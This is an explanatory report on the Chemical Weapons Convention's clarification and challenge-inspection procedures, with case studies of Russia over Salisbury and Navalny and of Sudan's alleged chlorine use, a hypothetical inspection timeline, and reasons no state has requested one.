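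If the government that requested the explanation is not satisfied with the reply, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then also call for a report from a group of experts, drawn from the OPCW's own staff if possible. The experts would have to work mostly from documents, because the clarification provisions give them no right to enter the suspected state. If the requesting government is still unsatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. The states involved can take part even if they are not Council members, and the Council can recommend any measure it thinks appropriate. The treaty sets no deadline for the second reply, the experts' report or the special session, so a suspected state or a Council reluctant to decide can stall the process at these stages.

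Paragraph 5 allows a state under suspicion to ask the Council itself to clarify the situation, which would be sensible for an innocent government with hostile neighbours. Paragraph 6 requires the Council to tell all members about every request.

Under paragraph 7, a state whose doubt has not been resolved within 60 days of its request to the Council can ask for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. It can ask sooner if it thinks the matter urgent. Article VIII requires a third of the members to support such a session, which now means 65 governments. Britain and its allies found enough support in June 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury, and the session told the OPCW's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, stressed in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General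 to the Executive Council* (2026) that this mandate did not extend to other countries, each of which would require a separate decision by the members.

A state can request a challenge inspection without first going through any of these procedures. Paragraph 2 says only that members "should" talk first, and paragraphs 2 and 7 both preserve the right to an inspection. A government can request one on the day its suspicion arises, or while it is still waiting out the ten days for a reply. The Council can stop an inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and failing to ask questions first is not one of those grounds. This freedom matters because asking questions first warns the suspected state and gives it ten days, which is long enough to empty a small warehouse.

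### Russia's replies over Salisbury and Navalny

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the substance was a Novichok, one of a family of agents the Soviet Union had developed, and gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied involvement, demanded samples and said the convention allowed ten days to reply. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March.

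Since paragraph 2 says "should", Britain probably broke no rule by hurrying. But its short deadline let Lavrov complain about procedure instead of answering. On 4 April Russia asked the Executive Council to back a joint investigation and lost, with 6 votes in favour, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Eight days later the OPCW, whose experts had come at Britain's invitation, confirmed what the British laboratory had found.

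The accusers followed the procedure more closely after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, in August 2020. A German military laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok agent, which the OPCW confirmed that October. On 5 October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under paragraph 2. Russia replied within the ten days, but it disputed the premise and put its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The 45 states did not accept this as an answer. Paragraph 2 gave them no further remedy because it sets a deadline for the reply but no procedure for judging it.

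Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026, the same four countries and the Netherlands wrote to Arias that samples from Navalny's body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Arias answered that any chemical used to kill through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether natural or synthetic. Russia circulated three notes in reply within three weeks. According to the OPCW statement, it also sent one about Salisbury, almost eight years after the attack there.

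### Sudan

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 16 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration imposed sanctions on al-Burhan and alleged that the army had used chemical weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, notes that the administration published no evidence. In May the Trump administration announced a formal finding, dated 24 April, that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024.

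That finding came under a 1991 American law, not the convention. It led to a first round of sanctions in late June, which restricted American exports to Sudan and Sudan's access to US government credit. In a letter to the UN Security Council on 24 May, Sudan (2025) called the allegations "baseless and unfounded". The foreign ministry also complained that Washington should have gone to the OPCW first. Kimball describes this step as a requirement, which overstates paragraph 2. Still, Washington had not said in its announcement where, when or with what chemical the attacks took place, so Sudan could hardly rebut the allegations in detail. On 29 May al-Burhan set up a national committee to investigate and said it would report immediately.

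Mauritania made the first request under Article IX on 4 June, in a note addressed to the Council's chair under paragraph 4. It cited the American finding and asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the war, whether Sudan possessed any or knew of any on its territory, and how the national committee could be impartial when the foreign ministry had already said that it did "not believe" the allegations. Mauritania also asked what the committee's timetable was and whether the committee had hired independent investigators.

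Chad sent a request on 11 June and Benin on 16 June, and Guinea-Bissau wrote in support, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). The United States, whose finding had prompted the requests, neither sent one nor wrote in support. Chad's request was awkward for Sudan because, according to the Sudan Tribune, Sudan says that the United Arab Emirates arms the RSF through Chad and Libya.

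The Council's chair forwarded the requests by 17 June and circulated Sudan's replies on 23 June. When the Council met on 8 July, Arias told it that his staff had been following the allegations but had received no "sufficiently substantiated elements" (the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025)). According to the Sudan Tribune, Sudan's delegation said that nobody could deal with the allegations objectively without seeing the information behind them, and that the United States had expressed willingness to supply data in the coming period. The Council took note of the questions and answers and kept the case open, deciding to "remain seized of the matter".

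Chad sent two more notes, dated 14 and 23 July. The OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) shows that the Council again decided in October to remain seized of the matter. At the same session, Sudan co-sponsored a decision on destroying what was left of Syria's chemical weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed direct talks between Washington and Khartoum.

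### The chlorine investigation and Sudan's own inquiry

The first detailed public evidence came from the French broadcaster France 24, which reported in October 2025 that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base, north of Khartoum, on 5 September 2024 and on the nearby al-Jaili oil refinery eight days later. The RSF held the refinery at the time. France 24 traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, which said that the Sudanese importer had promised to use it only for drinking water.

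That promise was plausible, because Kimball cites an estimate that 17 million Sudanese lack safe drinking water, and the RSF has destroyed treatment plants. A shipment of chlorine therefore proves little, and the case depends on what happened to the barrels afterwards. Kimball adds that only the army had the aircraft for such attacks. Human Rights Watch, commenting on the report, said the army may have used chlorine, which was a fair reading of the evidence at that point.

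The France 24 report did not lead to an OPCW investigation. On 24 November 2025 Arias told the members that he had still received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work. He said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) that the staff had no authority to take up a case on their own. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* acknowledged the work of Sudan's committee but demanded that Sudan admit the violation and dismantle its programme under OPCW supervision. In March 2026 the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) again asked Sudan to declare any production sites and munitions, and Arias's position was also unchanged.

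Sudan's committee produced an interim report for the Council's session in July 2026, more than thirteen months after al-Burhan had promised an immediate one. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the committee inspected sites, conducted interviews, and found no "material, technical, or documentary evidence" of chemical weapons use in the places it examined. A committee that picks its own sites can easily miss the right ones, and al-Burhan commands the army that this committee was investigating. The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, replied that domestic bodies were no substitute for independent verification and called for "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW.

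A second round of American sanctions took effect on 20 July, including a ban on flights to or from the United States by airlines owned by Sudan's government. Sudan's foreign ministry responded that it had offered, through a joint body, to let American experts investigate on the ground, and that Washington had never replied. If so, the United States passed up a chance to investigate, although a visit on Sudan's terms might have been less useful than it sounds. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), the government said a few days later that it was ready to work with the OPCW and had never meant the national committee to replace the treaty's own procedures.

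### The documents of September 2026

On 5 September 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents, videos and messages. It described a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, chlorine diverted from civilian use, and two sites linked to making and testing the weapons. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the material came from Middle Eastern security officials. Governments in the region have taken sides in Sudan's war, so the officials' motives are open to question. But the Post showed the material to more than two dozen intelligence officials, weapons inspectors and human rights experts, who found it credible but said that only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the matter.

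Days later Euronews published a report by former OPCW officials who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft over the al-Jaili refinery, barrel-like objects and strange-smelling emissions. About twenty workers then had trouble breathing. The team considered the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a chemical weapon. It suggested looking for any medical records the refinery clinic had kept.

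The new material was stronger evidence of a secret programme than of any particular attack. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, told The National that the videos were consistent with a chlorine weapons programme but did not show whether anyone had used the weapons. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, pointed out that making a device to spread toxic gas already breaks the convention. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so after two years inspectors might find little in the soil at al-Jaili. A store of modified gas cylinders would be much better evidence, if it was still there.

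The OPCW told The National that the clarification process was continuing and that its staff were ready to do more if formally asked. At the Council's October session, Sudan repeated that it opposed any use of chemical weapons and would keep cooperating, according to Sputnik. On 23 November, at the annual conference in The Hague, Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, said the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help investigating the reports of a stockpile. She also asked governments with relevant information to share it with her staff, Sputnik reported.

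Sudan told the same conference that it had treated the allegations with the "utmost seriousness" and that its committee had begun taking steps to verify them. The state news agency's account, in allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), does not mention an answer to Dallafior's offer.

### Twelve days and eighteen months

Sudan seems to have met its own deadline. Most of the delay came at stages for which the treaty sets no limit.

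| Step | Limit in Article IX | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Council forwards the request | 24 hours after receipt | Requests dated 4, 11 and 16 June 2025; forwarded by 17 June |
| Suspected state replies | 10 days after receipt | Replies circulated on 23 June |
| Expert group reports | None | No group reported by early December 2026 |
| Questioner can seek a special conference on an unresolved doubt | 60 days after the request, or sooner if urgent | Open to Mauritania from 3 August 2025; no session reported |

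Mauritania's request may have waited almost two weeks, although the treaty allows only one day. However, the surviving version of its note replaced an earlier one, so the Council may have received it later than its date suggests, which would make the wait shorter. Either way, this delay was minor compared with the year and a half that followed.

Mauritania's questions were part of the problem. It asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Sudan, without naming a place, date or chemical, and a government can simply deny that. It would have been better to ask which aircraft flew over al-Jaili on 13 September 2024 and what they carried. Mauritania could not have asked that in June 2025 because it was relying on an American finding that did not include such details. The United States presumably could have, but it did not file a request.

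Sudan's complaint about evidence is partly fair. Article IX requires a state to supply its information when it demands a challenge inspection, but not when it asks for clarification, so Sudan had no legal right to see the American file. But it could not answer the accusation convincingly without details. The complaint has been weaker since October 2025, when France 24 published two dates and two places. Sudan can check its own flight records for those days without help from Washington.

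States have a serious reason to keep some evidence back, because an army that knows which warehouse its accusers suspect can clear it. In August 2025, the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Syria's new government was cooperating, but security problems delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly scrapped. A hostile government could do the same on purpose, and much faster. This risk justifies an early inspection rather than eighteen months of questions that reveal nothing and leave the suspect plenty of time.

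Sudan has also had a seat on the Executive Council throughout, while Mauritania, Chad and Benin attended the July 2025 session as observers. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part when the Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection, but the clarification rules contain no such exclusion. Sudan cannot block a decision alone, because decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of the Council's members, or 28 votes. But the Council prefers consensus, which is harder to reach when the accused takes part as an equal member. On 24 November 2026 the conference approved a group of African members, not including Sudan, for the term starting in May 2027. Ordinary rotation may explain this, since Rwanda lost its seat at the same time, though some coverage treated Sudan's loss as a rebuke.

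Members still have unused options. Any of the three states that questioned Sudan could declare its answers inadequate and press for an expert group, which could now compare the committee's interim report with the published documents. Sudan could ask the Council to clear its name under paragraph 5. Any member could also bypass these steps and demand a challenge inspection, which the OPCW is equipped to carry out.

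Dallafior's offer of technical help is the easiest of these for Sudan to accept, and Sudan has said since July that it would cooperate. Such help can be limited. On three technical visits to Ukraine, OPCW experts worked on samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected, and they identified the chemical without saying who had used it. Ukraine was the victim and wanted the chemical found, but Sudan would be hosting a visit as the accused, so the visit would be worth much more if the experts could choose where to go, starting with the two sites in the Post's documents.

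## How would a chemical weapons challenge inspection run, hour by hour?

If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection, inspectors could be at the accused country's border within a day or two. That country could then keep them out of the suspected building for another four and a half days. They would have up to three and a half days inside, and their final report would be due a month after they finished. Paragraphs 8 to 25 of Article IX set out the procedure, and most of the time limits are in Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

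No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so exercises are the best guide to how one would run. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes 28 experts from eight countries talking through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical plant. In their scenario, the host government used the rules to reveal as little as it could.

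Suppose a country called Arvania suspects its rival, Belmark, of storing mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, in a warehouse in a port city. Belmark has never declared the building to the OPCW. Arvania has satellite photographs of trucks arriving at night and shipping records showing that the warehouse's owner imported a chemical used to make both ink and mustard agent. Both countries have seats on the Executive Council. Arvania sends its request at 8 a.m. on a Monday, the inspectors land at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and Belmark takes all the time the treaty allows.

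| When | Hours after landing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | | Arvania sends its request to the Director-General and the Council |
| Monday, 09:00 | | Deadline for the Director-General to acknowledge it |
| Monday, 20:00 | | Deadline for the Council to stop the inspection |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | 12 before | Deadline for telling Belmark which site Arvania means |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | 0 | Inspectors land |
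| Wednesday, 08:00 | 12 | Belmark must have started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | 24 | Talks at the airport about the perimeter must end |
| Thursday, 08:00 | 36 | Inspectors must have reached the site, where they start watching the exits |
| Sunday, 08:00 | 108 | Belmark must let the inspectors inside the perimeter |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | 192 | The 84 hours of inspection run out |
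| 72 hours after the team's return to The Hague | | Preliminary report due |
| 20 days after the inspection | | Draft final report due to Belmark |
| 30 days after the inspection | | Final report due |

### The request and the vote

Before sending its request, Arvania can ask whether the OPCW has a team ready. The request must name the country, the airport where the inspectors will enter, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation, the information behind the suspicion, and the observer Arvania wants to send. Arvania can withhold the site's location until the Director-General needs it to give Belmark its 12 hours' notice.

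The treaty sets no standard of proof. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought a request could rest on far less than conclusive evidence and need not reveal its sources. They assumed that anything sent to the Council would leak, so a government would want to rely on press reports and other public material where it could. They also expected the accused country to hear something before its formal notice. Belmark would probably get a copy of the request on Monday morning through its own seat on the Council. If it was hiding mustard agent, it would already know the location, even if Arvania had not named it.

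The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, under the red-light rule in paragraph 17 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. This takes three-quarters of all 41 members, not just of those who vote, so 31 must vote against the inspection. Neither Arvania nor Belmark can take part, which leaves 39 possible votes. The inspection goes ahead if at least nine of those 39 members support it, abstain or are absent. In the Council's 2018 vote on Salisbury, 17 members abstained, which would be more than enough to prevent a block.

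Only one of the three permitted grounds for stopping an inspection is easy to apply. A request to search the warehouse for missiles, for example, would clearly be beyond the convention's scope. The treaty does not define the other two grounds, "frivolous" and "abusive", and a hostile majority could interpret either word too broadly. But the Kyoto law professor Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), expects the rule to focus the debate on faults in the request. Belmark's friends would have to persuade 31 governments that Arvania was misusing the treaty, and saying that the photographs were blurry would not be enough.

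The Council also has little time to act, and if it does not meet within the 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead. In 2002 many of its members' representatives worked in Brussels, not The Hague, and they would need instructions from their governments before voting. In this case the members would also have to vote before they knew which building Arvania wants inspected, because their deadline is Monday evening and Arvania does not give the location until Tuesday.

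### From the airport to the fence

The Council's 12 hours start when it receives the request, while the separate 12-hour notice period ends when the inspectors land. If Arvania gave the location at once, the two periods could run together and a team could land around the Council's deadline. In practice, the team has to find a flight, and as of 2002 the OPCW had found both buying and chartering aircraft too expensive. The workshop's 30 inspectors had to take four scheduled flights with about six tonnes of equipment, so four of them went ahead to start the inspection's timetable.

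When the team lands, it gives Belmark the Director-General's orders for the inspection and a map of the boundary Arvania wants, called the requested perimeter. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and cannot cut through an existing security fence. If Arvania's line breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

Belmark can accept the line or propose an alternative within 24 hours. The alternative must contain the whole of Arvania's perimeter and should stay close to it. It should also meet at least two of three tests: the new area is not much larger, the gap between the lines is short and even, or people standing at the new line can see part of the old one. Belmark might propose a line around the whole freight yard next to the warehouse to keep inspectors away from something secret nearby while they wait, or to have more places to put drums. A larger area takes longer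 to search, but the inspectors lose more time if they argue about it. In the workshop's scenario, the inspectors accepted the host's line with one change, which moved it to the other bank of a river.

If the two sides cannot agree at the airport, Belmark must still bring the team to its own proposed line within 36 hours of landing. They can keep negotiating there for another 72 hours, after which Belmark's line becomes final. Belmark must still let the inspectors inside the perimeter Arvania originally requested within 108 hours of landing, so it cannot use the dispute over the outer boundary to keep them away from the warehouse indefinitely.

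The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, though others disputed this. A host might need some of that time to find the building's owner, get a plan of the building and put away secret papers. Adding the 12 hours' notice gives Belmark 120 hours, or five days, to prepare, and it has six days if it hears about the request on Monday morning.

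A factory that Belmark had already declared to the OPCW would open much sooner. The inspectors would have to reach it within 24 hours of landing, and at most types of declared site they could go in after a briefing of no more than three hours. This makes sense administratively, because the boundaries of a declared site are already on file and its staff can prepare for visits. But it also gives a cheating state the most time to clean up undeclared sites, where it is most likely to hide something.

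### Watching the exits

Twelve hours after the inspectors land, Belmark has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, including boats and aircraft. It can keep written logs, take photographs or film the gates. Asada calls this "utterly meaningless" if the host intends to conceal a violation, and according to the workshop's summary, the OPCW found the procedure just as unconvincing. Belmark could invite a few inspectors to the gates early, as an innocent government probably would, but it doesn't have to. On the minimum timetable, 48 hours can pass between the formal notice and the moment the first outsider reaches the fence.

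Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can use their own location-finding equipment to check that Belmark has brought them to the right place. They then film and log the traffic themselves, and can look inside departing trucks, subject to managed access. They cannot search people or departing private cars. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could concentrate only on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Someone could have taken incriminating records out in a private car.

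The team can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. This helps most at a factory. Asada thinks the five-day delay may be tolerable because making chemical weapons contaminates equipment so thoroughly that inspectors could find traces even after extensive cleaning. That argument is good for production plants but weak for the warehouse in Arvania's case, because sealed drums may leave no trace and a few trucks could move them in one night. Unless Arvania watched the warehouse closely by satellite or had someone in the port, the inspectors might find nothing.

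### Inside the warehouse

On Sunday morning Belmark has to let the team in. Under the definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the 84 hours begin when the inspectors get access and end when they leave the site, not counting briefings. The 84 hours include nights, and the team can stay longer only if Belmark agrees. The workshop's experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight writing up notes and eight resting.

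Suppose the inspectors find 200 drums that, according to the labels and the manager, contain the ink chemical. They cannot test every drum. The OPCW's staff estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples during an inspection: two from soil or surfaces, two or three of liquids and one or two of waste water. To have the results before they left, the inspectors would need to take the samples in the first 36 hours or so. They could X-ray or weigh other drums without opening them.

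The inspectors might learn more from paperwork than from chemical analysis. If the owner really sells to ink makers, there should be invoices, delivery notes and customers, and the quantities should match the imports. Overtime sheets might explain the trucks at night. Under the treaty, the inspectors are to start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, so they would probably ask for these records early. Language could be a problem. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

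Suppose also that one bay of the warehouse is locked, and Belmark says its navy keeps radar parts there. The treaty's managed access rules let Belmark remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present, let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, Belmark must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It could lift one corner of a cover, or let the team look in from the doorway while a single inspector walks through.

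Random selection is better at finding large stocks spread over similar buildings than at finding a single hidden project. In the workshop's scenario, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's fifteen rooms. If one room had held a secret weapons project, inspectors choosing at random would have had a one in three chance of picking it. But if a country kept weapons in five of fifteen identical bunkers, inspectors who opened five at random would have about a 92% chance of finding some. Several participants thought random selection was the wrong method for the laboratory. They would have had the inspectors walk past all fifteen rooms with the doors open and then pick five.

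Chemical tests involve a similar compromise. The OPCW's portable equipment uses software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, it reports only whether the sample contains any of the most dangerous listed chemicals, without naming the substance. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software does not report unlisted chemicals, so a newly invented poison would need a test at an outside laboratory. The workshop's participants suggested dropping the software and letting the host's officials watch the analysis instead.

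If Belmark will not open the locked bay on terms the inspectors accept, the treaty requires both sides to negotiate but does not name anyone to break a deadlock. Belmark cannot legally use secrecy to conceal a violation, but the inspectors cannot force the door. They can only record what they asked for, what Belmark offered instead and whether that was enough to settle the question. Domestic law can also restrict access, because the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, if a private owner refused entry, officials would need a criminal warrant, and a separate one for each owner if there were several.

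### Arvania's observer

The inspectors cannot include citizens of Arvania or Belmark. Arvania's only representative at the inspection is its observer, who can travel to the perimeter with the team, recommend what to look at and stay in touch with Arvania's embassy. The inspectors must keep the observer informed but do not have to follow the recommendations. Inside the site, the observer sees only what Belmark permits.

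The observer is most useful for passing on intelligence. Arvania might not want to tell 41 governments which bay it suspects, but the observer can tell the team leader in private. Belmark has reason to worry, since the observer works for a rival and does not have the inspectors' duty to keep secrets. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts responded by shutting the observer in a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something, so confining an observer can do a lot of damage to an innocent host.

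### The report and what the Council does with it

The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to The Hague to write a preliminary report, which goes to both countries and the Council. Belmark gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The OPCW keeps sensitive details in an appendix, which it does not send to every member with the rest of the report.

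The report might well be inconclusive. The workshop's participants doubted that a guilty government would let inspectors into a building with filled chemical shells in it, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. They expected an inspection to find at most "a whiff of cordite", which in Belmark might mean invoices covering only half of the imported chemical and a newly laid concrete floor in one bay.

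The Council then has to consider whether Belmark broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope and whether Arvania abused its right to ask. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, some of the treaty's negotiators insisted that each country should judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He concludes from the voting rules that the Council has that power. A decision against Belmark would need the Council's usual 28 votes, so abstentions would now help Belmark. If 17 members abstained, the Council could not find a violation even if the other 24 all voted for it.

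With enough votes, the Council can tell Belmark to correct the problem by a set date. If Belmark does not, the full conference of members can suspend some of its rights under the treaty. In serious cases the conference can recommend joint measures against Belmark or take the matter to the United Nations, but the treaty does not authorize force.

Belmark would probably accuse Arvania of abuse. In the workshop's scenario, the host demanded its expenses, its lost profits and punitive damages. Under the treaty, Arvania might have to pay only some of the inspection's costs, and only if 28 members found that it had abused its right to request one. An empty warehouse would not be enough to prove abuse, because inspections are meant to settle doubts, and Arvania had photographs and shipping records to justify its doubt. If it had invented those records, that could count as abuse.

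### How "anywhere, any time" became five days

The negotiators in Geneva started with a much stronger right to inspect. In February 1984 the United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* argued that regular visits to declared sites might not reveal cheating, so the treaty also needed challenge inspections. On 18 April Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty. According to the US Army, it allowed unimpeded access to any place a government controlled, and people came to associate it with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". The Soviet government controlled nearly every factory in its country, while most American factories were private, so the draft would have opened far more of Soviet industry to inspection.

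The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987. The United States then had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at its own nuclear weapons plants and secret aircraft programmes. More than five years after presenting its draft, it still had no detailed position on how the inspections should work.

Britain, meanwhile, was running practice inspections. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament in November 1990 that officials had completed six at government sites in two years (Hansard, 1990). They wanted to know whether Britain could prove that it was complying and still protect its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites. Britain had described the programme to the other negotiators in June 1989 (Hansard) and sent them its full analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990), in July 1990. The Czech and Slovak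 Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) appeared the same month.

At the 2002 workshop, John Walker of the Foreign Office summed up the lessons of the British trials, without separating the first six from later ones. The main finding was that staff could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepared carefully and set limits. This weakened the case for letting governments refuse inspections, and managed access lets hosts prepare and set limits as the British did.

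Hosts also learned from the trials to be completely open wherever they had nothing to protect, because inspectors then found them more believable elsewhere. When hosts did not know an answer, finding it worked better than guessing. But when they seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that they themselves were being led. Walker advised inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anything that did not fit and not let equipment dominate the visit. The programme's stated aims were about protecting an honest host, so its success is weaker evidence of how well inspectors could catch a dishonest one.

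In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing new rules for challenge inspections, according to FAS. By then Washington had given up its original demand. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper written to oppose the treaty, that this concession had helped put the talks on a fast track. It probably did, though it also protected American secrets. Australia offered a compromise text in March 1992, and the negotiators had a nearly complete treaty by 10 August, the date of the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). Under the final treaty, inspectors can still go anywhere and the host has no right to refuse, but the host gets about five days to prepare and can negotiate over what the inspectors see.

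## Why has no state ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Bertha knew of no request by the end of 2021 (*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2021), and none has become public since. A secret request is very unlikely, because any request must go to the Director-General and the 41 members of the Executive Council.

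Mathews (2006) recalls in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that in 1992 some of the people who wrote the treaty expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year early on. He was scientific adviser to the Australian delegation at the negotiations.

Governments and researchers have repeatedly alleged violations of the treaty. In 2000 the United States said that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, and in 2003 it repeated the charge in front of the other members. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its base at Guantánamo Bay. In Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, researchers have counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and blame the government for about 98% of them.

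Most explanations for why no state has requested a challenge inspection concern the United States, which has made many of the accusations and has satellites and agents to gather evidence for them. But they should also explain why Britain has never requested one, even though it has argued that members should use challenge inspections regularly.

### Exposing intelligence sources

A request for a challenge inspection must include the information behind it. Asada, a Kyoto law professor, thinks this is one reason the United States has been cautious, since the suspected state and any other violator could work out how it got the information. Tucker suggested the same reason for the lack of a request against Iran.

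Requesting a challenge inspection can reveal the intelligence behind the request, as an imaginary case at Tucker's 2002 workshop shows. In that case, the United States had three pieces of evidence against a chemical complex. A paediatrician had met a worker who said his plant made "gas warfare agents", infrared images showed unusual activity at night, and the Americans had intercepted a telephone call in which two managers argued about a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order. If the request mentioned the shortage, the managers would know that someone had been listening, and if it mentioned the worker, the government would start looking for him.

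A government requesting an inspection must name the location, even if it leaves out the telephone call and relies on weaker evidence. In 2003 the United States told the treaty's first review conference that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. That told Iran roughly what the Americans believed, but not which buildings it would need to empty to hide the evidence. A request would have revealed much more, so the need to protect sources probably explains part of the American reluctance to request an inspection in Iran.

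The fear of revealing intelligence explains less about Syria. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, so an accuser would not have needed secret evidence. This is only partly right, because a video of an attack does not show where the army stored the chlorine. But in April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites and publicly explained why they had chosen them. An inspection request would hardly have revealed more about what they knew.

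### Finding nothing

An accuser also has to consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is hiding chemical weapons at a particular site. Inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding the weapons if they were there, and would never report weapons that weren't there.

In 100 cases like this, 30 sites would have weapons. Inspectors would find them at 18 sites and miss them at 12. The other 70 sites would have no weapons, so 82 inspections would produce clean results. Since 12 of those 82 sites would have weapons, a clean result should reduce the government's suspicion from 30% to about 15%.

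A clean report, which has an 82% chance of happening, is useful to an intelligence analyst but a public defeat for the government that made the accusation. Most people will take it as an acquittal, although a 15% chance of a secret chemical arsenal is still alarming. The accused state can demand an apology, and other countries will be less willing to impose sanctions.

A clean result poses a different problem for an accuser that is nearly certain of its rival's guilt. If the accuser started out 80% sure, it would still be about 62% sure afterward, but the rival could then cite an international report that seemed to prove its innocence.

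Asada believes the United States thinks it may be better to leave a suspected state under suspicion, because an inspection that finds no violation could create a false sense of security and make it harder to justify acting alone. As evidence, he notes that American negotiators strongly opposed letting the OPCW's members rule on whether an inspected state had broken the treaty. That fits his explanation, though a government might want to keep such judgements to itself for other reasons.

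Chemical weapons are also harder to verify than nuclear ones, as UN inspectors found in Iraq in the 1990s. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if an OPCW team sent to Syria to investigate an attack found nothing, Russia could use that to discredit the OPCW.

A clean inspection can also help the government that asked for it. When the Americans found only empty tunnels at Kumchang-ni in North Korea, the result embarrassed them but was also good news, because they wanted to keep the Agreed Framework alive. A clean result is mainly a problem for a government that has already decided to punish the suspect. Washington has shown little sign of wanting reassurance about Iran and chemical weapons.

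The size of the alleged Iranian stockpile makes the lack of a request more puzzling. Moving several thousand tonnes of chemical agent in five days would require a great deal of traffic, so the chance of finding it would have been much higher than 60% if the Americans had known where to look. Either they did not know where to look, or they were less sure of the stockpile than they sounded.

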